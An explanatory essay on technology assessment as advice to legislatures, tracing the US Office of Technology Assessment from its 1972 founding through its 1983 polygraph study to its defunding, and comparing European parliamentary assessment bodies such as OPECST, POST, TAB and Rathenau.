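# Technology assessment as policy advice, and why decision-makers often did not accept it

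## What is technology assessment, and why did lawmakers want it?

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on society, including unintended ones, done to inform public decisions. The term entered American politics in the mid-1960s through Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut who chaired a House subcommittee on science. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide such studies, and from the 1980s several European parliaments set up bodies of their own. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. That decision was an extreme case of a problem assessors also face in other countries: politicians ask for a study and then ignore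 it, quote the convenient parts, or lose interest in keeping the office that wrote it.

### The definition in the 1972 Act

Technology assessment has no single authoritative definition, and people in the field usually turn to the U.S. *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*. In it, Congress gave a new office the modest basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applying technology. The office was to identify impacts, trace cause and effect where it could, look for other technical methods and programmes that might reach the same goal, compare their effects, and point out where research was missing. These effects could be physical, biological, economic, social or political. Congress committed to using the results as "one factor" in its deliberations, so members could read an assessment and still vote the other way.

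Daddario had worked out the idea more fully in a written statement of 1967. In his account, an assessor looks for desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, and traces them from direct effects to derivative ones. A new motorway's direct effect is shorter journeys, while its derivative effects include the suburbs that grow along it and the shops that close in the old town centre. By the time derivative effects appear, the road is only one cause among several. Daddario therefore wanted assessors to emphasise shorter-term impacts that natural science could measure, and largely left out changes in people's values. In 1971 the Legislative Reference Service, the forerunner of the Congressional Research Service, went further and asked assessors to weigh non-economic values too, and to foresee catastrophic consequences before a technology became entrenched.

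Technology assessment is related to forecasting, cost-benefit analysis and regulation, but differs from each. Around 1970, for example, Americans were arguing over whether the government should back a supersonic airliner. A forecaster would have estimated how many such aircraft would be flying in twenty years. A cost-benefit analyst would have put a money value on the hours saved, the fuel and the noise, and reported whether the benefits exceeded the costs. A regulator would have set a noise limit and enforced it. An assessor would have compared, for legislators, the likely effects on airports, people living near them, the atmosphere and other forms of transport if the government paid for the aircraft, delayed it or dropped it.

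In practice, technology assessment was never clearly separate from related fields. Daddario insisted that it "is not technological forecasting or program planning", though it drew on both. Three years later, President Nixon's National Goals Research Staff described it as "nothing more than a systematic planning or forecasting process". In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on European technology assessment, Nielsen and Klüver (2016) group it with risk assessment, environmental impact assessment and foresight studies, all of which grew out of the difficulty of governing modern technology and still borrow from one another.

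The distinction between assessment and regulation mattered most politically. Industry critics called the idea "technology arrestment", and supporters spent much of the debate denying that it was. Marvin Esch, a Republican from Michigan, told the House that the office would have informational functions, "not functions of control, or even recommendation". *The genie in the bottle*, an article in *Resources* magazine about the new Act, argued that assessment could promote technologies as well as restrain them, since useful ones may languish when no single producer can profit from them for long.

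Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, raised a deeper objection in 1970, when he told Daddario's subcommittee that technology assessment was "conceptually and practically impossible". He argued that human societies were too complex for any committee to work out the direct and derivative effects of a technology, even in hindsight. He wanted Congress to charge polluters a fee and let the market do the rest. Daddario denied any intention to police "every gadget that comes down", but his reply did not address whether anyone could foresee the effects. The National Academy of Engineering had offered a partial answer the year before. Its committee was initially worried that assessments would mainly obstruct technology, but after running trial studies with nearly 50 participants, it concluded that expert task forces could gather useful data on likely impacts and propose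 strategies for dealing with them. That is a much weaker claim than the one Ruff attacked, and it is closer to the "early indications" Congress eventually wrote into law. Ruff's remedy has the same problem, because somebody has to estimate the harm before setting the fee.

### Advice independent of the president

The complaint that led to OTA is older than the phrase "technology assessment". In the early 1960s federal spending on research was climbing, President Kennedy had committed the country to a Moon landing, and Congress had to approve programmes it could not judge. George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, said in 1963 that members had "to take a great deal on faith" but were not "the rubber stamps" of the administration. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska said that same year that the president could call on the whole scientific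 community, while congressional committees often relied on the testimony of the scientists who had conceived a programme and would "spend the money" if it passed. Even Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told Daddario's subcommittee that the executive's activities had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with them.

Despite this complaint, a 1964 staff study found no agreement on what kind of advisory body to create. It recommended more technically trained staff and better use of the National Academy of Sciences instead. The idea of technology assessment dates from 1966 and grew out of Daddario's increasing concern with pollution and other side effects of technology. From then on, supporters argued for assessment and for better technical advice to Congress together. By 1970 Daddario was arguing that only independent technical information could secure Congress's place as "an equal branch".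 Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican and a co-sponsor, told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

The historian Gregory Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, argues that the wish for advice independent of the executive did more to bring about the office than the wish to control technology. The best evidence in the legislative record is an amendment by Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat. The bill as drafted gave the office an eleven-member board made up of four members of Congress, four members of the public appointed by the president, the heads of two congressional support agencies, and the director. Brooks considered the agency heads to be under presidential influence too, and expected them and the president's appointees to choose the director, so he calculated that the board would side with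 the president by seven votes to four. The House accepted his alternative, a board of legislators, and then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats favoured it by 180 to 39, while Republicans split 76 to 79. Kunkle infers that the bill would have failed without the promise of advice for Congress alone. After negotiation with the Senate, the final Act put six senators and six representatives on the board, half from each party, with the director as a non-voting member. Outside experts sat on a separate advisory council.

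Much of this evidence comes from speeches made to win votes. Critics had just called assessment a disguised form of regulation, and Kunkle reports that supporters responded by talking more about information. The debates show which argument could win a majority, but they are weaker evidence of what Daddario privately hoped for. The board's actions after the bill passed are stronger evidence for Kunkle's reading. At one of its first meetings, in February 1974, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a study of generic drugs, on which manufacturers and administration experts had given his subcommittee contradictory testimony. The board went ahead without waiting for the advisory council, which was not due to meet for another month.

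Nielsen and Klüver give a different history, in which technology assessment began in the 1960s as a watchdog movement among academics who gathered alternative evidence on the long-term risks of chemical and nuclear technology to challenge an establishment that would not admit its errors. The two histories are compatible if theirs explains where the idea came from and the other explains why a majority of Congress would pay for it. Both strands appear in the Act's findings, where Congress listed the growing effects of technology and, immediately afterwards, the failure of existing agencies to provide "adequate and timely information, independently developed".

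Opponents of the bill mostly objected to the cost and the duplication. H. R. Gross, an Iowa Republican known for frugality, called the office "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, could not hire a few extra people. Mosher had already argued in the debate that auditors examine a programme afterwards, when the water is "over the dam". Lester Jayson, who directed the Legislative Reference Service, thought his agency could do the work with lower overheads. But he also warned, shrewdly it now seems, that any important assessment would be controversial, and that the body producing it would need respect, durable public support and insulation from powerful factions. He said no government agency had all of these.

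### Acceptance, and what usable advice needs

Jayson worried about what can be called acceptance, meaning decision-makers' willingness to commission assessments, take them seriously, use them and keep paying for them. The term does not refer here to public acceptance of a technology. A legislator who reads an assessment, weighs it and votes against its general conclusion has still accepted it in this sense, because Congress asked for assessments as one factor among several in its decisions.

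Acceptance can fail at any stage. Lawmakers may request no studies, which matters where their requests set the agenda. Under the 1972 Act, only a committee chairman, the board, or the director after consulting the board could initiate a study. Lawmakers may request a report and not read it, or read it and cite only the finding that suits a position they already hold. They may also withdraw funding, as Congress did in 1995 without repealing the Act. The German sociologist Renate Mayntz attributed much of this behaviour to politicians' need for support and survival. Hennen and Nierling write in *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* that even after years of good work, assessors still have to prove their usefulness as part of their daily business, because a parliament's membership changes and its groups have opposing interests.

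*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives a widely used account of what makes advice usable. When one scientist advises one decision-maker, the advice is useless unless it is salient, meaning that it bears on a choice the decision-maker faces while that choice is still open. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision-maker also has to judge which of them is credible. Credibility is the perception that information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Most politicians cannot check the science themselves, so they rely on proxies such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. When a second decision-maker has different interests, it also matters who framed the question and whose concerns the experts considered. These affect legitimacy, the perception that the process was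 unbiased and fair to the parties.

Cash and colleagues found that advice has to meet a minimum standard for each of the three qualities with several audiences at once, so strength in two does not make up for a serious lack of the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific review meant for the governments that had joined the UN biodiversity convention. It addressed questions that interested them little, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

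Efforts to strengthen one quality often weaken another. If politicians help choose the questions, the work becomes more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has distorted the science. Assessors who exclude politicians to protect the science risk answering questions nobody in power is asking. Inviting more interest groups can make the process fairer, but it can also shift the issue away from what the original client needed to know. These conflicts are not inevitable, and Cash and colleagues also describe cases where one effort strengthens more than one quality. The design of OTA shows the tension. A board of legislators from both parties kept the studies close to congressional business and gave each side an equal say, but scientists did not get the independent outside voice they had hoped to have in choosing topics.

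The framework has limits in explaining what happened to such offices. It comes from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, none of which is much like a legislature divided by party. It also includes thresholds but does not specify where they lie, so when nobody uses an assessment, one can always conclude afterwards that one of the three qualities must have been too low.

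### Anticipatory governance

More recent writers have treated technology assessment as part of a broader goal. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It depends on foresight about plausible futures, engagement with the public, and integration, which means getting scientists and engineers to reflect on these matters as part of their own work. The idea developed around the US government's nanotechnology programme. Critics objected that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars working so close to the laboratories would end up sharing the hubris they were meant to question. Guston replies that the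 approach may not be a complete solution, but it gives a say in technology's future to people who previously had none.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, turned the idea into advice for governments in its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024). The framework combines guiding values, strategic intelligence, engagement with stakeholders, agile regulation and international cooperation, and cites the surprise that greeted generative AI as a reason for governments to look further ahead. Technology assessment appears under strategic intelligence, alongside horizon scanning (the search for weak early signals) and foresight. The OECD wants governments to move from managing risks to "getting ahead" of a technology, through research agendas, technical standards and regulatory trials as well as legislation. This is a larger job than the one Congress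 gave OTA in 1972, which ended when the findings reached the committee. Anticipatory governance also includes the capacity to act on them.

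## How did the US office turn a request into a report?

A full OTA study usually took one to two years. Members of Congress decided whether it could start and whether OTA could publish it, while staff and outside experts did the work. The office's 1983 review of polygraph (lie detector) testing is a useful example because good records survive of the request, the advisers and the reception. Jack Brooks, whose amendment had put legislators in control of OTA's board, requested the review as chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations.

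### The board, the money and the staff

The Technology Assessment Board had twelve legislators, split evenly by chamber and party. It appointed OTA's director for a six-year term and could dismiss him sooner. Its chairmanship alternated between the chambers with each new Congress. The board also chose ten outsiders for the advisory council, where they sat with the heads of the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service. *The OTA Legacy*, the Office of Technology Assessment's archive of its work, lists the members of the last council, who included the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a retired president of Dow Chemical and a marketing executive from an Alaskan coal company. The council had little power because its duty was to review studies when the board asked.

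In the 1972 Act, the U.S. Congress gave OTA strong powers to get information. Executive agencies had to supply the data and technical help it requested, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. The board apparently never used its subpoena power, according to *Science and Congress*, a magazine article in The New Atlantis that argues for a body like OTA today. Congress also barred the office from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so it could collect and compare other people's evidence but could not run experiments to fill the gaps.

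In the early years some board members placed their own aides on the office's staff, which gave them more personal control over it. This led to a public row in 1977, when a Republican left the board complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had made it a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to monopolise OTA. The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took hiring away from the board. Peterson recalled that one senator threatened to halve OTA's budget, and that he replied he would rather have "half the budget and a credible organization". The change made the staff more independent, but it may also have given legislators less reason to think of the office as theirs.

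Congress still funded OTA every year. According to the Congressional Research Service, its appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked in fiscal 1992 and was about 5 per cent lower in 1995. The money paid for about 750 documents over OTA's lifetime. According to The New Atlantis, the mature office produced twenty to thirty reports a year, at around half a million dollars per project.

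From fiscal 1978 Congress also usually limited the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to a set number of staff employees, 130 at first and 143 from fiscal 1985 to 1995. Other counts reach about 200. The Congressional Research Service found no consistent measure of staffing, but noticed that the reported figure jumped to 193 in fiscal 1992 and suggests that OTA may have started to include contractors. Temporary appointments could also explain part of the gap. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, about two-thirds of its roughly 200 staff were researchers, and about 40 per cent of those were professionals hired for particular studies. Without these fifty or so people, the total is close to the cap.

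### Getting a study approved

A study usually began with conversations between OTA staff and congressional committee staff. OTA staff sometimes suggested topics, and they regularly surveyed the committees about what they would want next. The committee chairman then sent a formal request. Under the Act a chairman could act alone, but in practice OTA wanted the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and it usually consulted the leaders of other committees with a claim to the subject. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could answer the question, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director took a proposal to the board, which made the final decision.

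These checks protected OTA from partisan requests but kept most of Congress at a distance. A member who was not a committee leader or on the board had to persuade someone who was. John Gibbons, OTA's director from 1979 to 1993, described the problem this way: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." In a New York Times report, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, Leary (1995) described OTA as so insulated from ordinary members that many newcomers barely knew of it.

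Brooks had no such difficulty. He wrote to OTA on 3 February 1983 with the support of Frank Horton, the senior Republican on his committee. The committee had concluded in 1965, and again in 1976, that scientific evidence did not support polygraphs. Five weeks after the letter, President Reagan signed a directive that let agencies require employees to take a polygraph test during leak investigations and penalise those who refused. The Defense Department was meanwhile drafting rules for polygraph screening of people with access to highly classified information, including random repeat tests. Reagan's directive also dealt with secrecy agreements. The GAO's *National Security Decision Directive 84 and Proposed Revisions to DOD Directive 5210.48* (1983), testimony from Congress's auditors, put the number of people affected by the president's directive at about 2.5 million government employees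 and 1.5 million contractor employees.

The committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether scientific research showed that polygraph tests could tell truthful people from deceptive ones. In the foreword to *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), OTA explained that it had left out usefulness, privacy, constitutional rights and ethics, as requested. The committee kept the more political questions for itself. This scope was far narrower than the survey of effects described in the 1972 Act, but it made the job manageable. OTA published the result nine months after the committee's letter, as a technical memorandum, which was a smaller product than a full assessment.

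### The research and the advisory panel

Once the board had approved a full assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put together a small team. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review in which five staff members examined 18 reports, found that the average team had four people, including the project director, and that 11 of the 18 studies cost between $300,000 and $600,000. In the 1970s contractors wrote many of the reports. Later the staff wrote most of them, and contractors supplied case studies and data analysis. The polygraph study was closer to the older model. An OTA employee directed it, but its principal author was Leonard Saxe, a psychologist at Boston University.

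For each major study OTA also appointed an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticised drafts. OTA looked for members who disagreed and did not try to bring them to a consensus, because the office alone was responsible for the conclusions. OTA said that nearly 5,000 outsiders took part in its work each year, including those at workshops, although The New Atlantis puts the number at perhaps 2,000.

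The twelve people on the polygraph panel included the president of a polygraph firm, an official of a public employees' union federation, a professor of information law and several psychologists. Two of the psychologists, David Lykken of Minnesota and David Raskin of Utah, had run experiments that the study reviewed. They knew the evidence as well as anyone, but they also had an interest in how OTA judged it. With both on the panel, neither could influence OTA's judgment unopposed.

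The politicians who had asked for a study could easily lose touch with it during these months. The 1993 review team advised project directors to invite committee staff to panel meetings and to tell them about major changes. It also reported that OTA's managers disagreed about whether to meet with the committee often. Frequent meetings would have kept the committee interested, but they could also have let it influence the findings.

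Saxe's team surveyed federal agencies but ran no experiments of its own. It found that the agencies had given about 23,000 polygraph tests in 1982, more than three times as many as in 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave almost half of the 1982 tests. Agencies other than the NSA and the CIA had used only 261 tests to investigate leaks between 1980 and 1982, so the president's directive implied a large increase in a rare use of the polygraph.

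The team then reviewed the research, including six earlier reviews that had reported average accuracy from 64 to 98 per cent. OTA selected 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards, in which the test correctly identified from about 35 to 100 per cent of guilty people. Nearly all the usable evidence came from investigations of specific crimes, or laboratory imitations of them, where the examiner usually has a suspect and a known event to ask about. OTA concluded that the test did better than chance in these settings, with error rates "that could be considered significant". It found only four studies relevant to screening employees, all with serious flaws, and none had tested the uses the administration was proposing.

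Screening also had a mathematical problem that better equipment would reduce but not remove. OTA assumed that one person in 1,000 was doing something unauthorised and that the test was 99 per cent accurate. Testing 1,000 people would then probably catch the one guilty person but also flag about ten of the 999 innocent ones, so ten out of every eleven people who failed would be innocent. A Pentagon official later said that more than 115,000 of the department's employees had clearance for a closely held category of intelligence. On OTA's assumptions, testing all of them once would identify about 114 guilty people and wrongly accuse about 1,150. Given the research, 99 per cent accuracy was a generous assumption.

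### Review, publication and options

OTA staff and outside experts reviewed the draft of each assessment, the director approved it, and the board then decided whether to release it. For the polygraph memorandum, OTA thanked many people and agencies for information, advice or comments on drafts. They included the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, all of which used the polygraph, and the American Polygraph Association. Some products received less scrutiny. A 1984 background paper on missile defence, which angered the Pentagon, was one contractor's analysis, done without the usual panel.

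The Act let the board withhold a report from the public on grounds such as national security. Normally, OTA sent the full report to the committees that had requested it and a summary to every member of Congress, then published the report. According to The Scientist, finished reports reached Congress and the public at the same time. Either way, the requesters could not keep unwelcome findings hidden for long, and their opponents could quote the report too.

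OTA's reports typically ended with a set of policy options. Leary wrote that the office was prohibited from recommending a single policy, and many of its staff believed the same. The 1993 review team found no such rule in the Act or in any policy of the board or the director. Seven of the 18 reports contained open or implied recommendations, and the team thought solid evidence supported those in three of the seven. Avoiding recommendations was mostly a custom, and a sensible one for an office that answered to both parties. But one leading congressman complained to the New York Times that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead of a list.

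More seriously, about eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of what their policy options would cost, whether they would work or what side effects they might have. When the review team asked project directors how they had developed the options, the most common answers were brainstorming among the staff and the director "sitting and thinking". Current and former congressional staff said almost unanimously that options without analysis were of no use to them. OTA's managers had put the 18 reports forward as examples of good policy analysis, so the typical report may well have been weaker.

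The reports' length also made them harder to use. The average report in the sample ran to 254 pages, about half had no index, and most of the current congressional staff interviewed said they usually had time only for the summary. Some also complained that studies arrived too late for the bills they were meant to inform. The same interviewees rated OTA's work very highly overall, often above that of any comparable organisation, so a committee could respect a report and still get little from it.

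### From the polygraph study to a law

On 26 July 1983, three months before OTA's findings were ready, Brooks secured an amendment to a defence bill that blocked the Pentagon's new polygraph rules until the following April. He wanted to give Congress time to review them. Gibbons presented OTA's conclusions at a hearing on 19 October. The same day, the Justice Department announced that administration policy would allow government-wide polygraph screening of employees with access to highly classified information.

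In November the House Committee on Government Operations adopted its own report, *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983). OTA had written that research did not establish the validity of the test for screening. The committee went further and said that the administration should not go ahead. The division of labour worked as intended, with OTA judging the evidence and elected members deciding what to do about it. Six Republicans dissented, including Robert Walker of Pennsylvania, who would be one of OTA's prominent critics in 1995. Horton did not join them. The dissenters may not have been rejecting OTA's science, because the committee's report also attacked a separate plan to make officials submit their writings for review for the rest of their lives.

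In January 1984 Brooks introduced a bill on both subjects, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4681* (1984). The administration had not changed its mind, and that September General Richard Stilwell, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that he disagreed with the OTA study, according to the CIA's record of the session, *Polygraph Hearings Before the Subcommittee on Investigations of the House Armed Services Committee*. The agencies had supplied information and advice for the study, but this did not oblige them to accept the result.

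The Congressional Record reprinted the study on 1 December 1987, according to its index entry for *Office of Technology Assessment*. The next year Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limits private employers' use of the tests. The New Atlantis writes that Congress did so "based in no small part on these findings". That is plausible, because OTA's doubts about screening applied to job applicants in a shop or a bank as much as to intelligence staff. But the magazine offers no evidence of how members made up their minds, and Brooks's committee had opposed polygraphs since before OTA existed. For him the study mainly strengthened a case he was already making. The law exempts federal, state and local government, so it did not stop the agencies he had asked about from testing their own employees.

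## How did other countries build their own versions?

The creation of OTA in Washington set off similar debates in Europe. These often took more than a decade, according to *Modeling Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Relational Terms*, a comparison of twelve European bodies by van Est, Ganzevles and Nentwich. In Germany, the debate began in 1972, and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, did not agree to an office until 1989.

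European parliaments also had a different problem from Congress, which wanted advice that did not come from the president. In most European countries the majority in parliament keeps the government in office, so a study that embarrasses a minister also embarrasses the minister's supporters in parliament. The founders therefore needed an arrangement that both government and opposition would tolerate, and they came up with several.

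The table compares six bodies, drawing mainly on their own accounts in two collections. TAB, the German office, coordinated *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe* in 2012, and EPTA, the European network of such bodies, produced the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* in 2017.

| Body | Who chooses topics | Who does the work | Who answers for the reports | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
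| OPECST, France | The leadership of either chamber, or a committee | Members of parliament, with staff | The office's members, who vote on publication | Parliament |
| Committee for the Future, Finland | The committee | Members, with commissioned researchers | The committee | Parliament |
| POST, United Kingdom | A board of parliamentarians and scientists | Staff and visiting fellows | The same board | Parliament |
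| TAB, Germany | The Bundestag's research committee | Scientists under contract, with outside experts | The committee approves them; the director answers for the science | The Bundestag |
| STOA, European Parliament | A panel of members | Outside contractors | The panel | The European Parliament |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | Its own board | Its own researchers | The institute | Government and the science sector |

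### Politicians who write the reports

The French parliament created its technology assessment office, OPECST, by a unanimous vote in 1983. During debates on nuclear power, space and cable networks, members had concluded that they could not assess the government's big technological decisions. The office has 18 members of the National Assembly and 18 senators, chosen in proportion to party strength, and the chair alternates between the two chambers every three years.

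Opposition members can request a study, because the leader of a political group, 60 members of the National Assembly or 40 senators can ask the bureau that runs either chamber to refer a subject to OPECST. OPECST then appoints one or more of its own members as rapporteurs, who are in charge of the report. A rapporteur first checks what researchers already know and whether a useful answer is possible in the time available, and may change the question. One study of biofuels was broadened this way to cover non-food farm products in general.

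The rapporteur then holds hearings, visits sites and collects the views of companies, unions and environmental groups, with help from a parliamentary official and sometimes from outside specialists. Rapporteurs can investigate any state agency and see its documents, except those on military matters or state security. If they run into difficulties, they can ask for the powers of a committee of inquiry. At the end, OPECST's members vote on whether to publish, and according to the office, the vote is mostly unanimous.

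In France, politicians write the reports under their own names and may recommend a course of action, which OTA's staff usually avoided. In December 2011, for example, the deputy Christian Bataille and the senator Bruno Sido reported on nuclear safety and the future of the nuclear industry. Legislators have more reason to read a report when their colleagues wrote it. But this also means that people with constituencies and party careers must judge disputed evidence. A council of 24 experts assists them, but the politicians decide the conclusions.

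Finland's Committee for the Future is a full parliamentary committee with 17 members from all parties. Parliament set it up in 1993, after a recession, and made it permanent in 2000. It meets twice a week behind closed doors, and it neither prepares legislation nor reviews the budget. Members choose every subject except one, a report on the country's long-term prospects that the government sends to parliament once every four-year term. The committee has one permanent scientific expert and a modest budget for commissioning research.

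The Finnish committee's strongest claim to influence is its members' later careers. Jyrki Katainen chaired it between 2003 and 2007, then became finance minister and, in 2011, prime minister. The committee reports that a considerable proportion of ministers have sat on it, although it admits newly elected members do not compete hard for a place. It also says it attracts ambitious "rising stars", so these members might well have reached high office without serving on it.

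### Staff who work for parliament

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began as a charity outside Parliament, and learned societies and scientific foundations funded it for its first three years. Both Houses took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000. Members could therefore try the office before Parliament paid for it or committed to keeping it.

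POST's board has ten members of the House of Commons, four from the House of Lords and four scientists and engineers from outside Parliament. In EPTA's 2017 table, the office had a director, six scientific and technical specialists, two assistants and usually five or six fellows. Its direct running costs were about £500,000 a year, roughly what OTA had spent on one or two studies. The full cost was higher because Parliament also supplied the offices, computing and training. POST now covers subjects well beyond science, and its recent briefings deal with legal aid and children in care as well as smart meters and deep-sea mining.

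The Bundestag chose to buy its assessments from a research institution. After a tender, it signed a three-year contract in August 1990 with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, which later became part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Since 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has worked under five-year contracts. The current contract runs until 2028, according to KIT's press release *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023). KIT appoints TAB's director in consultation with the Bundestag's research committee, but it cannot tell TAB's staff what to write for parliament.

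Any party group on the research committee, or any other Bundestag committee, can propose a subject. A small group of members, one from each party, discusses the proposals with TAB's director and presents a unanimous selection to the full research committee for a decision. In one round before 2012, members suggested nearly 70 subjects and TAB had room for 12. TAB employed eight scientists at the time. It commissions outside experts to report on the central questions, holds workshops where these experts meet members of parliament, and writes the final report.

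The system still works in much the same way. On 24 June 2026 the committee approved the programme for 2026–27, which includes new projects on artificial intelligence, health and sustainable technologies. TAB says the programme came from proposals by all party groups and the specialist committees. TAB has also added faster products. Its activity report for 2024 and 2025 lists short studies on current issues and regular scans for emerging technologies alongside its full assessments (TAB, 2026).

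The European Parliament relies even more on outsiders. Its assessment body, now called Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), began in March 1987 as an 18-month trial. Parliament's leadership made it permanent in 1988, on condition that it served every standing committee. In 2015 the Parliament enlarged STOA's governing panel from 15 members to 24, drawn from eight committees. Any committee or individual member can submit a proposal, and the panel may accept it, change it, merge it with another or reject it.

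A secretariat then hires universities, research institutes or consultancies, mostly through multi-year framework contracts. This gives a small unit access to specialists in almost any field, but the Parliament's own staff gain less experience of writing for legislators.

### Bodies that also serve the public

The Dutch education ministry founded the Rathenau Institute in 1986 to serve both parliament and public debate. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences oversees it, and the minister appoints its board from names its sitting members propose. Every two years the board chooses themes for its programme after consulting a council of academics, business people, politicians and journalists. It asks the House of Representatives for its opinion before completing the programme. The minister also comments on the programme and forwards it to both chambers of parliament.

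In EPTA's 2017 table, Rathenau had about 50 employees and a budget of around €5 million, making it far larger than TAB or POST. This is partly because it also studies how the Dutch science system works. That work can put the institute at odds with its founder. For example, one study concluded that investment in priority fields such as nanotechnology and genomics had not improved the country's international position.

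The early Danish Board of Technology had the same double audience. Parliament created a temporary board in 1986 and replaced it with an independent public institution in 1995. The board was supposed to spread knowledge about technology, give parliament ideas for action, and build on action research, in which researchers work with the people a problem affects. Its methods included consensus conferences, where a panel of citizens questions experts and writes up its conclusions. The board lost its public status in 2012 and became a foundation that is funded by project income.

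Norway copied the Danish board in 1999 at its parliament's request. The government appoints the 15 board members and pays for the work (about €1.1 million a year, according to EPTA's table), but leaves supervision to the national research council. No member of parliament may sit on the board, on the principle that "one should not give advice to oneself", whereas OPECST is based on the opposite view. The Norwegian rule makes the board more independent, but parliament may also feel less responsible for the board's future because it has no seat on it.

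Switzerland first placed technology assessment in the executive branch. René Longet, then a member of parliament, had complained that the Swiss could vote on milk prices but not on whether to adopt new technologies. In 1992 the Swiss Science and Technology Council, part of the Federal Department of Home Affairs, began a four-year assessment programme. Parliament later wrote the task into federal research law. The programme moved to the Swiss academies of sciences in 2008 and became a foundation, TA-SWISS, in 2016.

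The Swiss office has only five full-time posts, funded by the state and independent organisations. A committee of about 15 people decides which projects to run and which research group wins the tender. For each project, the office assembles 10 to 20 experts, who review the plan, the interim results and the final report.

### The European network

These bodies meet through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), founded in 1990 under the patronage of Enrique Barón Crespo, then president of the European Parliament. A council of parliamentarians and board members runs it, and the presidency changes every year. Greece handed the presidency to Luxembourg in November 2026 at a conference in Athens on urban mobility.

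Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must operate in Europe, do technology assessment or similar work for a parliament, and have its own budget and secretariat. Bodies that do not meet all these conditions can become associates, which have no vote on the council. Any three members can propose a joint project if they leave it open to the others. In March 2026 EPTA's *Full Members* listed 14 full members and 10 associates, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and Chile. Denmark, a full member in 2012, had become an associate.

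### Two ways of comparing the offices

Gotthard Bechmann's *Consequences, addressees, patterns of institutionalization and rationality* sorts assessment into three models according to the roles of scientists, politicians and the public. In the instrumental model, assessors give politicians early information about consequences and options, and the politicians decide. The public hears about the results but has no real influence. Bechmann traces this model to Emilio Daddario, the congressman behind OTA.

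In the elitist model, eminent scientists arbitrate technical controversies. Bechmann's examples are the British royal commission and the "science court", a proposed panel that would rule on disputed facts much as judges do. He objects that this moves decisions from elected institutions to experts with no democratic mandate, so that science "sits in judgment of its own projects". In the participative model, the public helps to evaluate the technology. Assessors still supply facts, but they also identify who has an interest in the technology and who will bear its effects, and they bring the conflicts between these groups into the open.

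A dispute in Catalonia shows how the models differ. Campaigners used a citizens' initiative to ask the regional parliament to ban genetically modified crops. The parliament's advisory board, half politicians and half representatives of scientific institutions, requested three scientific reports before the debate. This followed the instrumental model, although the board also sent the reports to the campaigners. Under the elitist model, a panel of scientists would have ruled on whether the crops were safe and expected everyone to accept the answer. Under the participative model, assessors would have involved farmers, seed companies and consumers in judging the crops, including effects that had little to do with safety. Bechmann warns that public discussion of this kind may end with more disagreement than agreement.

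TAB, POST and STOA mostly follow the instrumental model, the early Danish board leaned towards the participative one, and Rathenau combines the two. None of them lets scientists make the final decision. But Bechmann's categories barely distinguish offices by who controls them. OPECST and TAB both exist to inform legislators' decisions, yet politicians write OPECST's reports and scientists write TAB's.

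The relational model deals with control. In it, van Est and colleagues place each office among four spheres: parliament, government, science and technology, and society. They then look at nine points where people from these spheres can shape its work:

- the clients
- the funding
- the evaluation of the office
- the board
- the work programme
- the permanent project staff
- the wider project team
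- the methods for public participation
- the review of projects

For each point, research teams divided 100 per cent of the involvement among the four spheres. A sphere's overall score was the average of its nine percentages.

Four spheres, namely parliament, government, science and society, can be involved in 15 combinations, eight of which include parliament. The researchers found four of those eight in use. Parliament dominated in France, Finland and the European Parliament. It shared involvement with science in Germany, Britain and Catalonia, and with science and society in Denmark and Flanders. All four spheres had a substantial part in the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. Austria had a different pattern, in which government and science shared involvement and parliament had a minor role.

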